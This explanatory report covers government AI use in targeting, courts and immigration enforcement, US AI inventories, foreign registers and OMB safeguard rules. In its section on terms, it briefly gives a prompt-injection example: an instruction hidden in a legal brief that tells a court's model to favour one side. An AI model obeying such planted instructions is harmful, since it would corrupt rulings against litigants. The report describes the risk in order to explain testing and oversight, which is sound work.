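# Monitoring Government Use of AI in National Security, Courts and Other High-Stakes Agencies

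## What governments are trying out, and why it needs watching

A state monitors its own use of AI by finding out which AI systems its agencies use, testing them, and checking what the systems and their users do in real work. This matters most in high-stakes agencies, the public bodies whose decisions can take away a person's liberty, life, income or legal status, such as armies, intelligence services, police forces, tax offices and courts. Some now use AI for work that used to take trained staff hours or days, such as picking out targets, drafting rulings or working out where a person lives.

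### Three systems

The US military finds and ranks targets with the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. According to UA.News' *US provides Saudi Arabia with AI targeting tool*, which relays a report by Deutsche Welle, Maven takes in satellite feeds, drone video and other intelligence, and its machine-learning models identify objects and attach a confidence score to each possible target. The system then recommends strike options, suggests weapons and ranks courses of action, and a human either orders the strike or seeks further approval, according to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. Deutsche Welle notes that the human check does not always take place, though UA.News gives no cases. In Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, a Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Another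 official credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran.

In Los Angeles County, half a dozen civil judges gained access in February 2026 to Learned Hand, a tool that runs on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The tool takes in legal motions, sometimes hundreds of pages of them, along with samples of the judge's writing. It produces summaries and draft tentative rulings, which the judge must review and edit before adopting, court officials told the Los Angeles Times in *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). Two months later, a court spokesperson gave a narrower account in CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), saying the testing used only motions that judges had already decided. The contract allows the tool to be used on live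 cases, and the court would not say whether litigants know about the tests.

The civilian example comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people. Its officers use ELITE, another Palantir product. According to La Opinión's *ICE rastrea a inmigrantes con ELITE, la app de Palantir* (2026), the user guide lists about a dozen sources of data, including addresses, criminal records, immigration files and court judgments, and some of these records concern US citizens. ELITE turns the data into dossiers, lists and maps of people ICE might deport, and scores how reliable each person's address is. Deportation officers act on the results. In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), five ICE officials said the app is standard on every deportation officer's phone, and one officer said new recruits could open it before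 their background checks were complete.

### Terms

A pilot is a limited use of an AI system meant to show whether an agency should use it more widely. Deployment is use in the agency's ordinary work, where the system's outputs affect real people. The Los Angeles project is a pilot, due to run into early 2027 at a cost of a little over $300,000. Maven is deployed, and in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make it a program of record, meaning a permanent program with its own budget. The distinction is less clear once a pilot handles real cases, because a bad output can then harm someone just as it could in deployment.

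An evaluation is a structured measurement of how well a system, or a person working with it, does a defined task. Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, is an attempt to make a system fail or to misuse it in order to find weaknesses. For a court tool, an evaluation might count the errors in a few hundred summaries, while an adversarial test might hide an instruction in a legal brief, telling the model to favor one side. Merken reports in *Un tribunal de Louisiane achète des serveurs d'IA* that a Louisiana appeals court building its own AI tools hopes to screen filings for such instructions.

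In an audit, someone independent of the team that runs the system checks the system and the agency's conduct against a stated rule or standard. Auditors depend on logs, which are stored records of requests, outputs, actions and the people who made or approved them. A refusal occurs when a model declines to do what its user asks.

### Three things that can fail

The model can be wrong. Language models sometimes invent court cases. The researcher Damien Charlotin has counted nearly 90 cases in California's state and federal courts since August 2024 in which people made mistakes while using AI. Learned Hand's maker says its software checks every sentence of a draft order against the cited sources. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results when CalMatters reported in May.

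Officials who rely on a model can also fail, even when the software works as designed. On February 28, 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports what officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said went wrong. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express), which retells Bloomberg's reporting, describes the sequence. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the listing passed into Maven. Intelligence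 staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then had days to review more than 1,000 targets, including this one, and confidence in the listing stayed high throughout.

Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that no evidence puts its software at fault. Both statements could be true, in which case staff were relying on a check that the supplier did not consider its job. However, this account relies on unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had not released its report by late September.

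Problems with relying on AI can be harder to notice in a courtroom. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that a suggested ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. He said the same about human law clerks, so the concern predates AI. A judge outside the pilot said that even a rejected draft becomes a reference point.

The third possible failure is using a system for the wrong purpose. In January 2026 an ICE investigator created records on eight people who were observing immigration arrests in Maine. The government says he believed they might threaten officers. Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* reports that the government also acknowledges that his entry on one of them, Carlyn Williams, led to a border stop in March. The software was a case-management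 system and not clearly AI, though ICE is moving such records onto a platform with built-in analytics. An accuracy test can show whether a name and license plate are correct, but not whether the investigator should have entered them.

The same question applies to ELITE. ICE investigators prepared voter records for possible use in the app, according to Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*. Palantir says nobody ever integrated voter rolls into the app, but a Homeland Security official, speaking on background, could not confirm this.

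Each kind of failure needs a different check. Tests before use can expose a bad model. To find bad reliance, someone has to watch officials work with the outputs under the time pressure they really face. A bad purpose may become apparent only when a reviewer goes through the logs and asks who searched for whom and what law allowed it.

### How a government differs from a private customer

People facing deportation or trial cannot switch agencies the way a customer can switch banks, so an agency that uses bad software does not lose customers over it. Often they do not know that software played a part. US law on computer matching can require agencies to notify people, and let them verify the data, before acting against them. In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) found no clear sign that anyone whom ICE targeted through ELITE received such notice, but they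 caution that there is too little public information to settle whether the law covers ELITE.

The state can also use force, and a correction may come too late for someone it has already deported or killed. Outsiders are also less able to correct it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that military and intelligence work is often classified, that legislatures often lack access and expertise, and that government contracts often require zero data retention. Under such a contract, the supplier keeps no record of what users asked or what the model answered, so it cannot police its own customer. Secrecy held back even Congress after the Minab strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes members still pressing for the findings in July, more than four months after the strike.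 Legal immunity also shields governments and many officials from claims for damages that a private firm would have to answer.

### The argument that AI removes human checks

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, May 2026) argues that constitutions rely not only on formal checks such as courts and legislatures, but also, implicitly, on leaders needing other people to carry out their orders. That need creates three more checks, and the paper argues that AI could weaken all of them.

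Officials can resist illegal orders, a safeguard that would disappear if AI replaced them. A US official who refuses to break the law has some protection against dismissal, and one who complies may face prosecution under a later president. Officials also have consciences. An AI system has none of these incentives by default, and the paper predicts that developers will optimize it for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. Forethought cites South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, when several military commanders refused orders, as a recent example of such resistance.

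Leaks are another check. The public learned of the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government disclosed them. Engineers will build government AI to protect secrets, so an administration could give its most controversial work to systems that won't leak it. The last check is the time a large operation takes when people run it, which gives a court a chance to halt it partway. If software completes the same operation before a judge can hear the case, the people it harmed can only seek a remedy afterward, and remedies against the federal government are hard to win. A court may also struggle to establish that the government was behind an anonymous online action.

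The argument is a forecast, and it depends on two conditions. The first is that AI replaces officials rather than just assisting them. This has not happened in the three systems above, where a commander, a judge or a deportation officer still acts, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that AI has yet to transform the executive branch. The second is that the systems are designed to be obedient. That is a choice, and proposals for law-following AI aim to change it by having systems refuse illegal orders. The historical evidence is also mixed, since human soldiers carried out the killings at My Lai before other people exposed them.

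Still, a check can weaken while people remain formally in charge. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one before the Minab strike, and no member of the team reviewed the site. Staff cuts, not AI, shrank the team, but faster targeting left the remaining reviewers less time to notice that this review was missing. Forethought sees a possible compensation in the records that AI systems create automatically, which in principle make the systems easier to audit than people. These records help only if the agency keeps them and lets an outsider read them. If AI does take over work from people who might have refused to do it or leaked it, logs will have to provide part of the check those people provided.

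### The case for faster adoption

The state also harms people when its courts take too long to rule. Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand, recalls that when he was a law clerk, cases sat on his desk for nearly a year because he lacked five free hours to read the motions. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the backlog is real. O'Keefe and colleagues do not oppose AI in government, and some of them want it to have an expansive role.

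Advocates of faster adoption also argue that agencies become competent with AI by using it. An agency that has never bought, tested or run modern AI has few staff who can tell when a supplier's claims are wrong, and it will struggle to supervise the companies it regulates. It may also end up adopting AI hurriedly in a crisis. Recent events lend this some support. Maven's user base doubled within nine months of 2026, largely because a war began, and ELITE reached officers' phones while ICE was adding more than 12,000 employees. Staff in both cases lacked a gradual rollout in which to learn where the tool goes wrong.

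Safeguards can make the delay worse. Forethought, which wants more rules, concedes that some of them may slow adoption and that a democracy has to survive foreign competition. Some safeguards, such as keeping a log, take an agency little time, but months of approvals for a transcription tool could do more harm than the tool ever would. The claimed benefits of AI also need evidence. Pentagon officials describe Maven as a way to make better decisions faster, but in *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm.

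### The stages of monitoring

Monitoring a system starts with knowing it exists. US civilian agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. ELITE appears in Homeland Security's inventory, but the public learned about its maps and dossiers from internal ICE materials that the news site 404 Media obtained.

The agency then has to classify the system. US rules reserve their strictest safeguards for high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Homeland Security does not classify ELITE as high-impact and describes it as a tool that produces standardized address data. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues cite an officer's sworn testimony that it was used to find "target rich" areas. If the testimony is right, this classification has exempted a targeting tool from the checks that the later stages depend on.

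The next step is to evaluate the system and test it adversarially before anyone relies on its outputs. A pilot follows, and is most useful when the agency has decided in advance what result would stop it. The Los Angeles contract includes a roadmap for testing Learned Hand in criminal, family and probate divisions, but officials would not describe in detail to CalMatters how they would judge whether it was safe to expand into criminal and family courts.

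Once the system is deployed, someone has to watch what it and its users do in real work. Someone with authority then has to act on the findings by fixing, restricting or switching off the system. After Minab, Palantir built tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Those tools need testing too, because staff who expect software to catch stale intelligence may again stop looking for it themselves.

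## Registers of government AI: what they record and what they miss

Of the three systems described above, only ELITE appears in the US inventory of government AI. The Pentagon, which uses Maven, does not have to report its AI uses. The reporting rules cover only the federal executive branch, so they do not apply to a county court trying out Learned Hand. For agencies that report, the inventory is usually the easiest way for outsiders to learn that a system exists. Its reliability depends on who fills it in, what they may leave out and whether anyone checks the entries.

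### How an entry is made

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issues the instructions for reporting AI uses. For the latest round, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to list every AI use in development, in a pilot, in operation or retired since the previous list. This covers AI the agency built or bought, including AI embedded in other software. Each entry covers one "use case", a specific scenario in which an agency applies AI to its work, so one product can have several entries. Under the guidance, staff who are unsure whether to report a use should include it.

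An agency typically starts with a data call, in which headquarters asks each office what AI it has. The person responsible for each use then fills in a form, stating what problem the AI should solve, what it outputs, when it started, who supplied it, what data trained or tested it, whether it involves personal information and whether it has a security authorization. They also state whether the use is high-impact, and if they answer yes for a deployed system, they answer further questions about safeguards. Agencies write many of the answers in their own words, which helps explain how ELITE could enter the inventory as a tool for standardizing addresses.

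For 2025, agencies had to submit their lists to OMB by December 22 and post a public version on their own websites by January 28, 2026. OMB checks the submissions against its required fields and merges the lists into one file on GitHub. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* that OMB was compiling the agencies' public lists. The merged file therefore has the same gaps as those lists. The guidance does not direct OMB to look for uses that an agency failed to report.

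### What agencies can leave off

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies submit no AI inventory, and civilian agencies omit any AI that is part of a national security system. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless the agency is developing a tool for its own use, has agreed to move the AI into operations, or already uses it to control or significantly influence decisions about individuals.

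Reporting rules are lighter for common commercial products. OMB lists 20 everyday tasks, including drafting documents, summarizing long reports, transcribing interviews and writing code, and an agency can report each task once however many offices do it. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, has one file of individual uses and another of consolidated ones. This spares agencies from filing hundreds of entries for the same chatbot, but the categories don't show what depends on each task. The same category could cover summarizing a report for a press office and summarizing the file of someone facing deportation. The agency must list the deportation use individually if it decides that the use is high-impact, so whether the public can see it depends on the agency's own classification.

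An agency can also report a use to OMB but withhold it from the public, on the same legal grounds that let it refuse a freedom-of-information request. It should remove only the details it cannot release, and OMB forbids withholding anything to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or embarrassment. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, acknowledged leaving some information out of its 2025 inventory because of legal and policy restrictions, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) had already recommended limiting an exception for sensitive law enforcement uses.

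### The 2025 count

The merged inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 uses. Press reports disagree about how fast the total grew because they start from different figures for 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, which is the growth from OMB's first merged list for 2024, with 1,757 uses from 37 agencies (FedScoop, 2024). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%, which is the growth from the final 2024 total of 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, reached after more reports came in. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also uses the final total and gives 69%. The final total is the better baseline because both lists are then complete. The number of agencies for 2025 is less clear, since Brookings counts 41 and GovExec counts 56.

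Even the 69% rise in entries overstates the growth in AI use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 after it started including research and development uses that it had previously left out. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. NASA's 407 additional entries make up more than a quarter of the government-wide increase, and entries from the rest of the government grew by about 51%. The Department of Health and Human Services added 176, although GovExec credits it with driving the growth.

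Older figures give further reason to doubt that NASA's jump reflects adoption. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that NASA had reported 390 uses for fiscal year 2022. NASA's count then fell to 18 and rose again to 425. GAO worked from the lists that agencies sent to OMB, which can include uses they withhold from the public, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, NASA is unlikely to have dropped almost all of its AI and then readopted it. Energy's count has also changed with the definition of research, rising in 2023, falling in 2024 and rising 330% in 2025. Excluding both agencies lowers growth to about 40%.

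Some of that 40% rise probably reflects greater use of AI. Brookings notes that 26 agencies reported more uses than the year before and nine reported for the first time, though a first report can reflect better compliance. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that new uses, better reporting and NASA probably all contributed to the rise.

The total is also a poor measure of how much AI the government runs. About 9% of the entries describe retired uses. Of the entries that give a stage, nearly 60% are pilots or uses that have not started. But the total can understate use, because a single consolidated entry can cover a chatbot available to thousands of employees. An OMB official said more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

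The entries are also hard to follow from year to year. Some agencies do not keep the identification numbers that would let a reader track a system whose name has changed, and Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 uses between 2024 and 2025. Most entries do not record whether the agency or a contractor developed the system. The inventory also leaves out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body the Trump administration set up in early 2025.

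### The Agriculture inspection

The Department of Agriculture runs food benefits and farm loans, which affect people's incomes. Its 2024 AI inventory listed 82 operational uses, but inspectors could not verify that the list was complete or accurate, because the department relied entirely on a yearly data call in which the people responsible for each use reported it themselves (USDA Office of Inspector General, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, May 2026).

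The inspectors also checked whether each use had an authorization to operate, a senior official's formal decision that a system's security risks are acceptable. The department requires this authorization before any system goes into operation. Of the 82 uses, 73 had none and did not appear in the department's security tracking system. Two of the nine authorized uses lacked required documents. The inspectors blamed the department for putting the rollout of AI ahead of security and governance.

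A missing authorization does not mean that anyone had broken into a system or that its outputs were wrong. The inspectors found that the department had no way of knowing whether its inventory was complete, but they did not name a system that it had missed. In the same report, they marked the department as compliant with the requirement to publish an inventory every year, so an agency can meet that requirement with a list that nobody can verify.

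USDA agreed to add an AI checklist to all its technology purchases by June 30, 2026. Staff must confirm that a use is in the inventory before the chief AI officer approves the purchase. USDA had also planned, in its AI compliance plan, to search its authorized systems for AI during fiscal 2026. That search alone would have missed AI uses without authorization, and 73 of the uses already in the inventory had none.

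Weak inventories like Agriculture's were common. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed for fiscal 2022, and two of them included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

### Checking a self-reported list

An auditor can check a self-reported list against records created for other purposes. Purchase records are the most accessible because the government publishes many of its contracts. In January 2026 the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and investigates fraud in pandemic relief loans, signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir for what contract documents called a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp." *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the inspector general found the pilot missing from the agency's AI inventory. The agency was open about the project, and announced in July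 that it was expanding the work (SBA, 2026). The inspector general also considered the pilot high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed.

SBA had never published an AI inventory before March 2026. Its officials told GAO (2026) that they could not determine why, citing poor documentation and staff turnover. According to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*, the agency had an internal list of 21 uses from 2024, and officials said all of them had been shut down, paused or never deployed by March 2025. Poor record-keeping explains these gaps at least as well as concealment does, and contract records reveal omissions from either cause.

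Purchase records miss free tools, software that staff write themselves, and AI features that a supplier adds to a product the agency already owns. An agency's security team can fill part of that gap by logging connections from the agency's computers to known AI services and comparing them with the approved list. This is one way to find what the Agriculture inspectors call shadow AI, or tools employees use without approval. Traffic logs show little about why someone used a tool, and they miss AI on personal phones or inside software that runs on the agency's own machines.

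License counts show how widely an agency has distributed a product. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes estimated license counts for its consolidated categories, which give outsiders a rough sense of scale that the list of uses lacks. But many employees with a license may never open the software. Staff surveys can reveal what people do with a tool, including uses that no purchase record would show, but employees have a reason not to report uses their agency forbids.

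Each of these sources is incomplete in a different way, so comparing them gives an auditor a rough estimate of what is missing. If an auditor finds 60 AI systems in purchase records and only 40 of them are in the inventory, the inventory is missing a third of those systems. The auditor then has reason to look for unlisted systems that the agency did not buy.

Some AI uses are missing from a register only because they have not been published yet. In August 2026 the FBI's chief AI officer told a conference that the bureau had 139 approved uses, while its public inventory from January listed 50. The bureau said that further approvals would appear in the next annual inventory (FedScoop, *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*, 2026). An approved use may not be running yet. But because OMB encourages agencies to update their inventories during the year and does not generally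 require it, a police tool can operate for most of a year before it appears in the public inventory.

### Registers in other countries

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers fewer tools than the US inventory but can give much more detail about each one. It applies to algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Each record has a short plain-language summary and a longer technical part that describes the tool's role in the decision, its data and its risks. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but it is voluntary for police forces and local councils. Compliance was slow, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records were online by January 2025.

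The Dutch algorithm register opened in December 2022, and publishing in it was initially voluntary. It covers simple rule-based algorithms as well as AI, and ministries, provinces and cities all contribute to it. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government bodies about their AI. They reported 433 systems, about 5% of which were in the register. Some of the 433 were still experiments, and the survey also relied on self-reporting, but the bodies reported far more systems to the auditor than they had published voluntarily.

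Canada published the first version of its federal AI register in November 2025, listing more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. Officials assembled it from existing material, including published impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and documents released under access-to-information law. This was a quick way to start, but it could easily miss systems that nobody had assessed or asked about.

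The European Union's AI Act will legally require companies that supply high-risk AI, and public authorities that use it, to register it in an EU database. This covers areas such as welfare benefits and the courts. Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control will contain fewer details and go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. The Act does not cover AI used solely for military, defense or national security purposes.

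The non-public section of the EU register is a compromise that the US inventory lacks. A US agency that withholds a law enforcement use from the public still reports it to OMB, but OMB is part of the same administration. In the EU, designated authorities, often data protection regulators, can see the hidden entries and have powers to investigate. This could be a check on agencies if those regulators have enough staff and independence to use it. It does not help a migrant find out whether software played a part in a decision. The opposite approach is to give one institution its own register, as Brazil has done for AI in its courts.

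### Freedom-of-information requests and independent trackers

A register contains what an agency chose to write about a system, whereas a freedom-of-information request can obtain the agency's internal documents. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions used machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's internal fairness analysis. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the analysis had found a statistically significant disparity in who was selected for investigation, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said that a human always made the final decision, and it would not reveal which groups the system flagged more often. A register entry would probably not have included the analysis's findings,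 but the charity could not have asked about the system without knowing that it existed.

Such requests are slow, and agencies can refuse them on security or law enforcement grounds. Requesters can get only what an agency has kept. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains which AI prompts, outputs and audit trails count as federal records. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that the retention rules don't cover AI that an employee uses for "personal convenience". If agencies read that phrase broadly, they may have nothing to release about how an official used a chatbot while working on someone's case.

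Independent trackers collect such documents along with news reports, contracts and court papers. In Canada, a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a list of 303 automated tools in government in 2024, more than a year before the official register appeared. The Public Law Project keeps a similar list for the UK. In the United States, the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes the Trump administration's AI policy, tracks news stories and reports of federal AI use. *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* (2026), by the same group, presents the FBI's two figures alongside examples from benefits, health care and immigration enforcement. Trackers like this depend on what reporters and auditors have already found, so they are better at showing patterns than at discovering unknown systems. The group's choice of examples also reflects its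 politics.

Outsiders also preserve old versions of the official lists. Volunteers downloaded the 2024 US inventory in February 2025 for the Data Rescue Project's *Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), and the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union hosts a copy of the web page for OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). These copies matter because agencies edit their inventories after publishing them. Several did so around an April 2026 compliance deadline, and some removed the high-impact label from uses that had carried it, which readers cannot tell from the current file alone.

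## Required safeguards for high-impact systems, and what auditors found

Under current US rules, the high-impact label determines whether an agency has to test an AI system, assess its effects and let people appeal. The agencies that removed the label in April 2026 therefore also removed those duties. The director of OMB set the rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually known as M-25-21. It gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI.

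The safeguards do not apply to national security systems or the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon must apply them to its other AI, but without an inventory, outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

### The "principal basis" test

The high-impact label depends on whether an AI system's output "serves as a principal basis" for a significant decision, but the memo does not define that phrase. The wording is "a" principal basis, not "the" principal basis, so an AI output could be one of several. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But a footnote lets agencies use AI in the steps leading to a sensitive decision without applying the label if the output is not actually a principal basis for that decision.

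The memo also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. In law enforcement, they include identifying suspects, forecasting crime, face recognition, tracking people's location, and decisions about bail or parole. Others cover risk assessments of foreign nationals, detection of benefit fraud, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The agency must publish a summary of its reasons, and OMB can request the full determination.

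The wording of the list weakens this presumption. Read literally, the list covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision in one of those areas. An agency that sees its face-matching tool as a mere aid to officers could argue that the presumption never applied. The 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced had a broader list, which covered AI that would control or significantly influence the outcome. However, Langevin (2026) points out in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the phrase "principal basis" was already in the 2024 definition of AI that affects people's rights.

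### The minimum safeguards

Before deployment, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks. If the supplier withholds the code, model or data, the agency can query the system and examine the outputs. It can also give the supplier test data and ask for the results, but then the supplier runs the test. The memo sets no maximum error rate, so a system can complete testing even if it performs badly.

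The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when the agency will reassess it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. An official then signs to accept the risk, which makes that person responsible for the decision to proceed.

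Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for harmful effects and for changes in the system, its data or the way staff use it. Operators need periodic training specific to the tool. The agency must provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the harm from an error.

Agencies must give people affected by a decision made with AI access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate." They can use an existing appeals process. They must also give users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate. But Langevin's comparison of the two memos shows that M-25-21 dropped the 2024 requirements to give public notice in plain language and to notify affected individuals. People who aren't notified may appeal a decision without knowing to challenge the software's part in it.

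### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

An agency can run a sensitive system without the full safeguards if it grants a waiver, runs the use as a pilot, or decides that the use is not high-impact.

To waive a safeguard, the chief AI officer must assess the particular system and conclude in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer cannot delegate this decision and must recertify it every year. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

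A pilot is exempt from the required safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. The agency must still let people opt in or out where possible, and should apply the safeguards where practicable. The memo does not set a maximum number of users or months.

Classifying a use as not high-impact takes less work than waiving a safeguard, because the agency doesn't have to recertify the decision each year. This may be one reason waivers are rare. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes only one waiver in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy waived the tool's independent review, but it did not need a waiver because it classified the tool as not high-impact.

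If a high-impact use lacks a safeguard and has no exemption, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. The memo sets no penalty for failing to do so. It also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a noncompliant system cannot sue under it.

### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and compared the answers with their inventories. The results varied widely.

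| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Reported safeguards for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
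| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about an appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the label from a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Removed the label from its two deployed high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels |
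| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update and did not respond |

Veterans Affairs has most of the government's high-impact uses and did the most visible work on safeguards. But a completed inventory field shows only that the agency says a safeguard exists. NASA's spokesperson said its guardrails were in place, while the agency's inventory listed two as incomplete. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the 2025 data from Veterans Affairs had less detail about protecting veterans than the 2024 data.

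An agency can have a legitimate reason to remove a label. The two uses that Energy reclassified were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An office assistant may well have no significant effect on anyone's rights, in which case the original label was wrong.

Homeland Security did not post its update until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). By then it had filled in most of the safeguard information for its high-impact uses, but some of its other changes are harder to defend. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and erased its published safeguard answers. ICE moved a license plate reader back to a pilot ten months after it became operational and deleted its safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress."

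Other changes in the same update were more encouraging. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact. ICE retired Hurricane Score, which had rated immigrants from one to five since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. ICE gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the deadline contributed. The update also showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

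### Is the category too narrow?

High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, down from roughly 16% in the equivalent categories for 2024, according to FedScoop. But the number of high-impact uses rose, because the whole inventory grew. Twelve percent of 3,611 is about 430 uses, while 16% of even the larger 2024 total is about 340. NASA's hundreds of new research entries helped lower the share.

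Agencies determined that another 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. Adding them would raise the high-impact share to about 15%. Homeland Security's January inventory had 46 such uses, nearly as many as the 51 listed as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The 46 included ELITE. For most of them, the department reasoned that the AI only supported a decision.

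Critics consider this a loophole. Friedler argued that high-impact AI usually informs a person who then decides, so it can be very hard to tell whether the output was a principal basis for the decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process. The problem predates M-25-21. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* describes how Homeland Security classified 33% of its 2024 AI uses as affecting safety or rights, then downgraded several immigration tools.

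Friedler's alternative could require an impact assessment and an appeals process for every search or transcription tool that an official uses on a case. An agency with few AI specialists might then have them spend most of their time on low-risk software, or might buy less of the software that would help people. The memo tells agencies to keep risk management proportionate to the expected risk.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, has made the most detailed case for reading "high-impact" narrowly. In August 2026 it advised agencies that AI for writing job announcements or evaluating applicants is generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) explains that OPM bases this on the official's own review, which it says justifies the decision when the official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning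 and adopts the result. OPM does not claim that human oversight alone exempts a tool. It also said agencies had been too cautious and that failing to adopt AI could make hiring slower and worse.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that agencies would not have to apply the safeguards to tools that summarize and recommend job candidates, which can strongly influence who gets hired. He and OPM agree that labeling a tool high-impact does not ban it.

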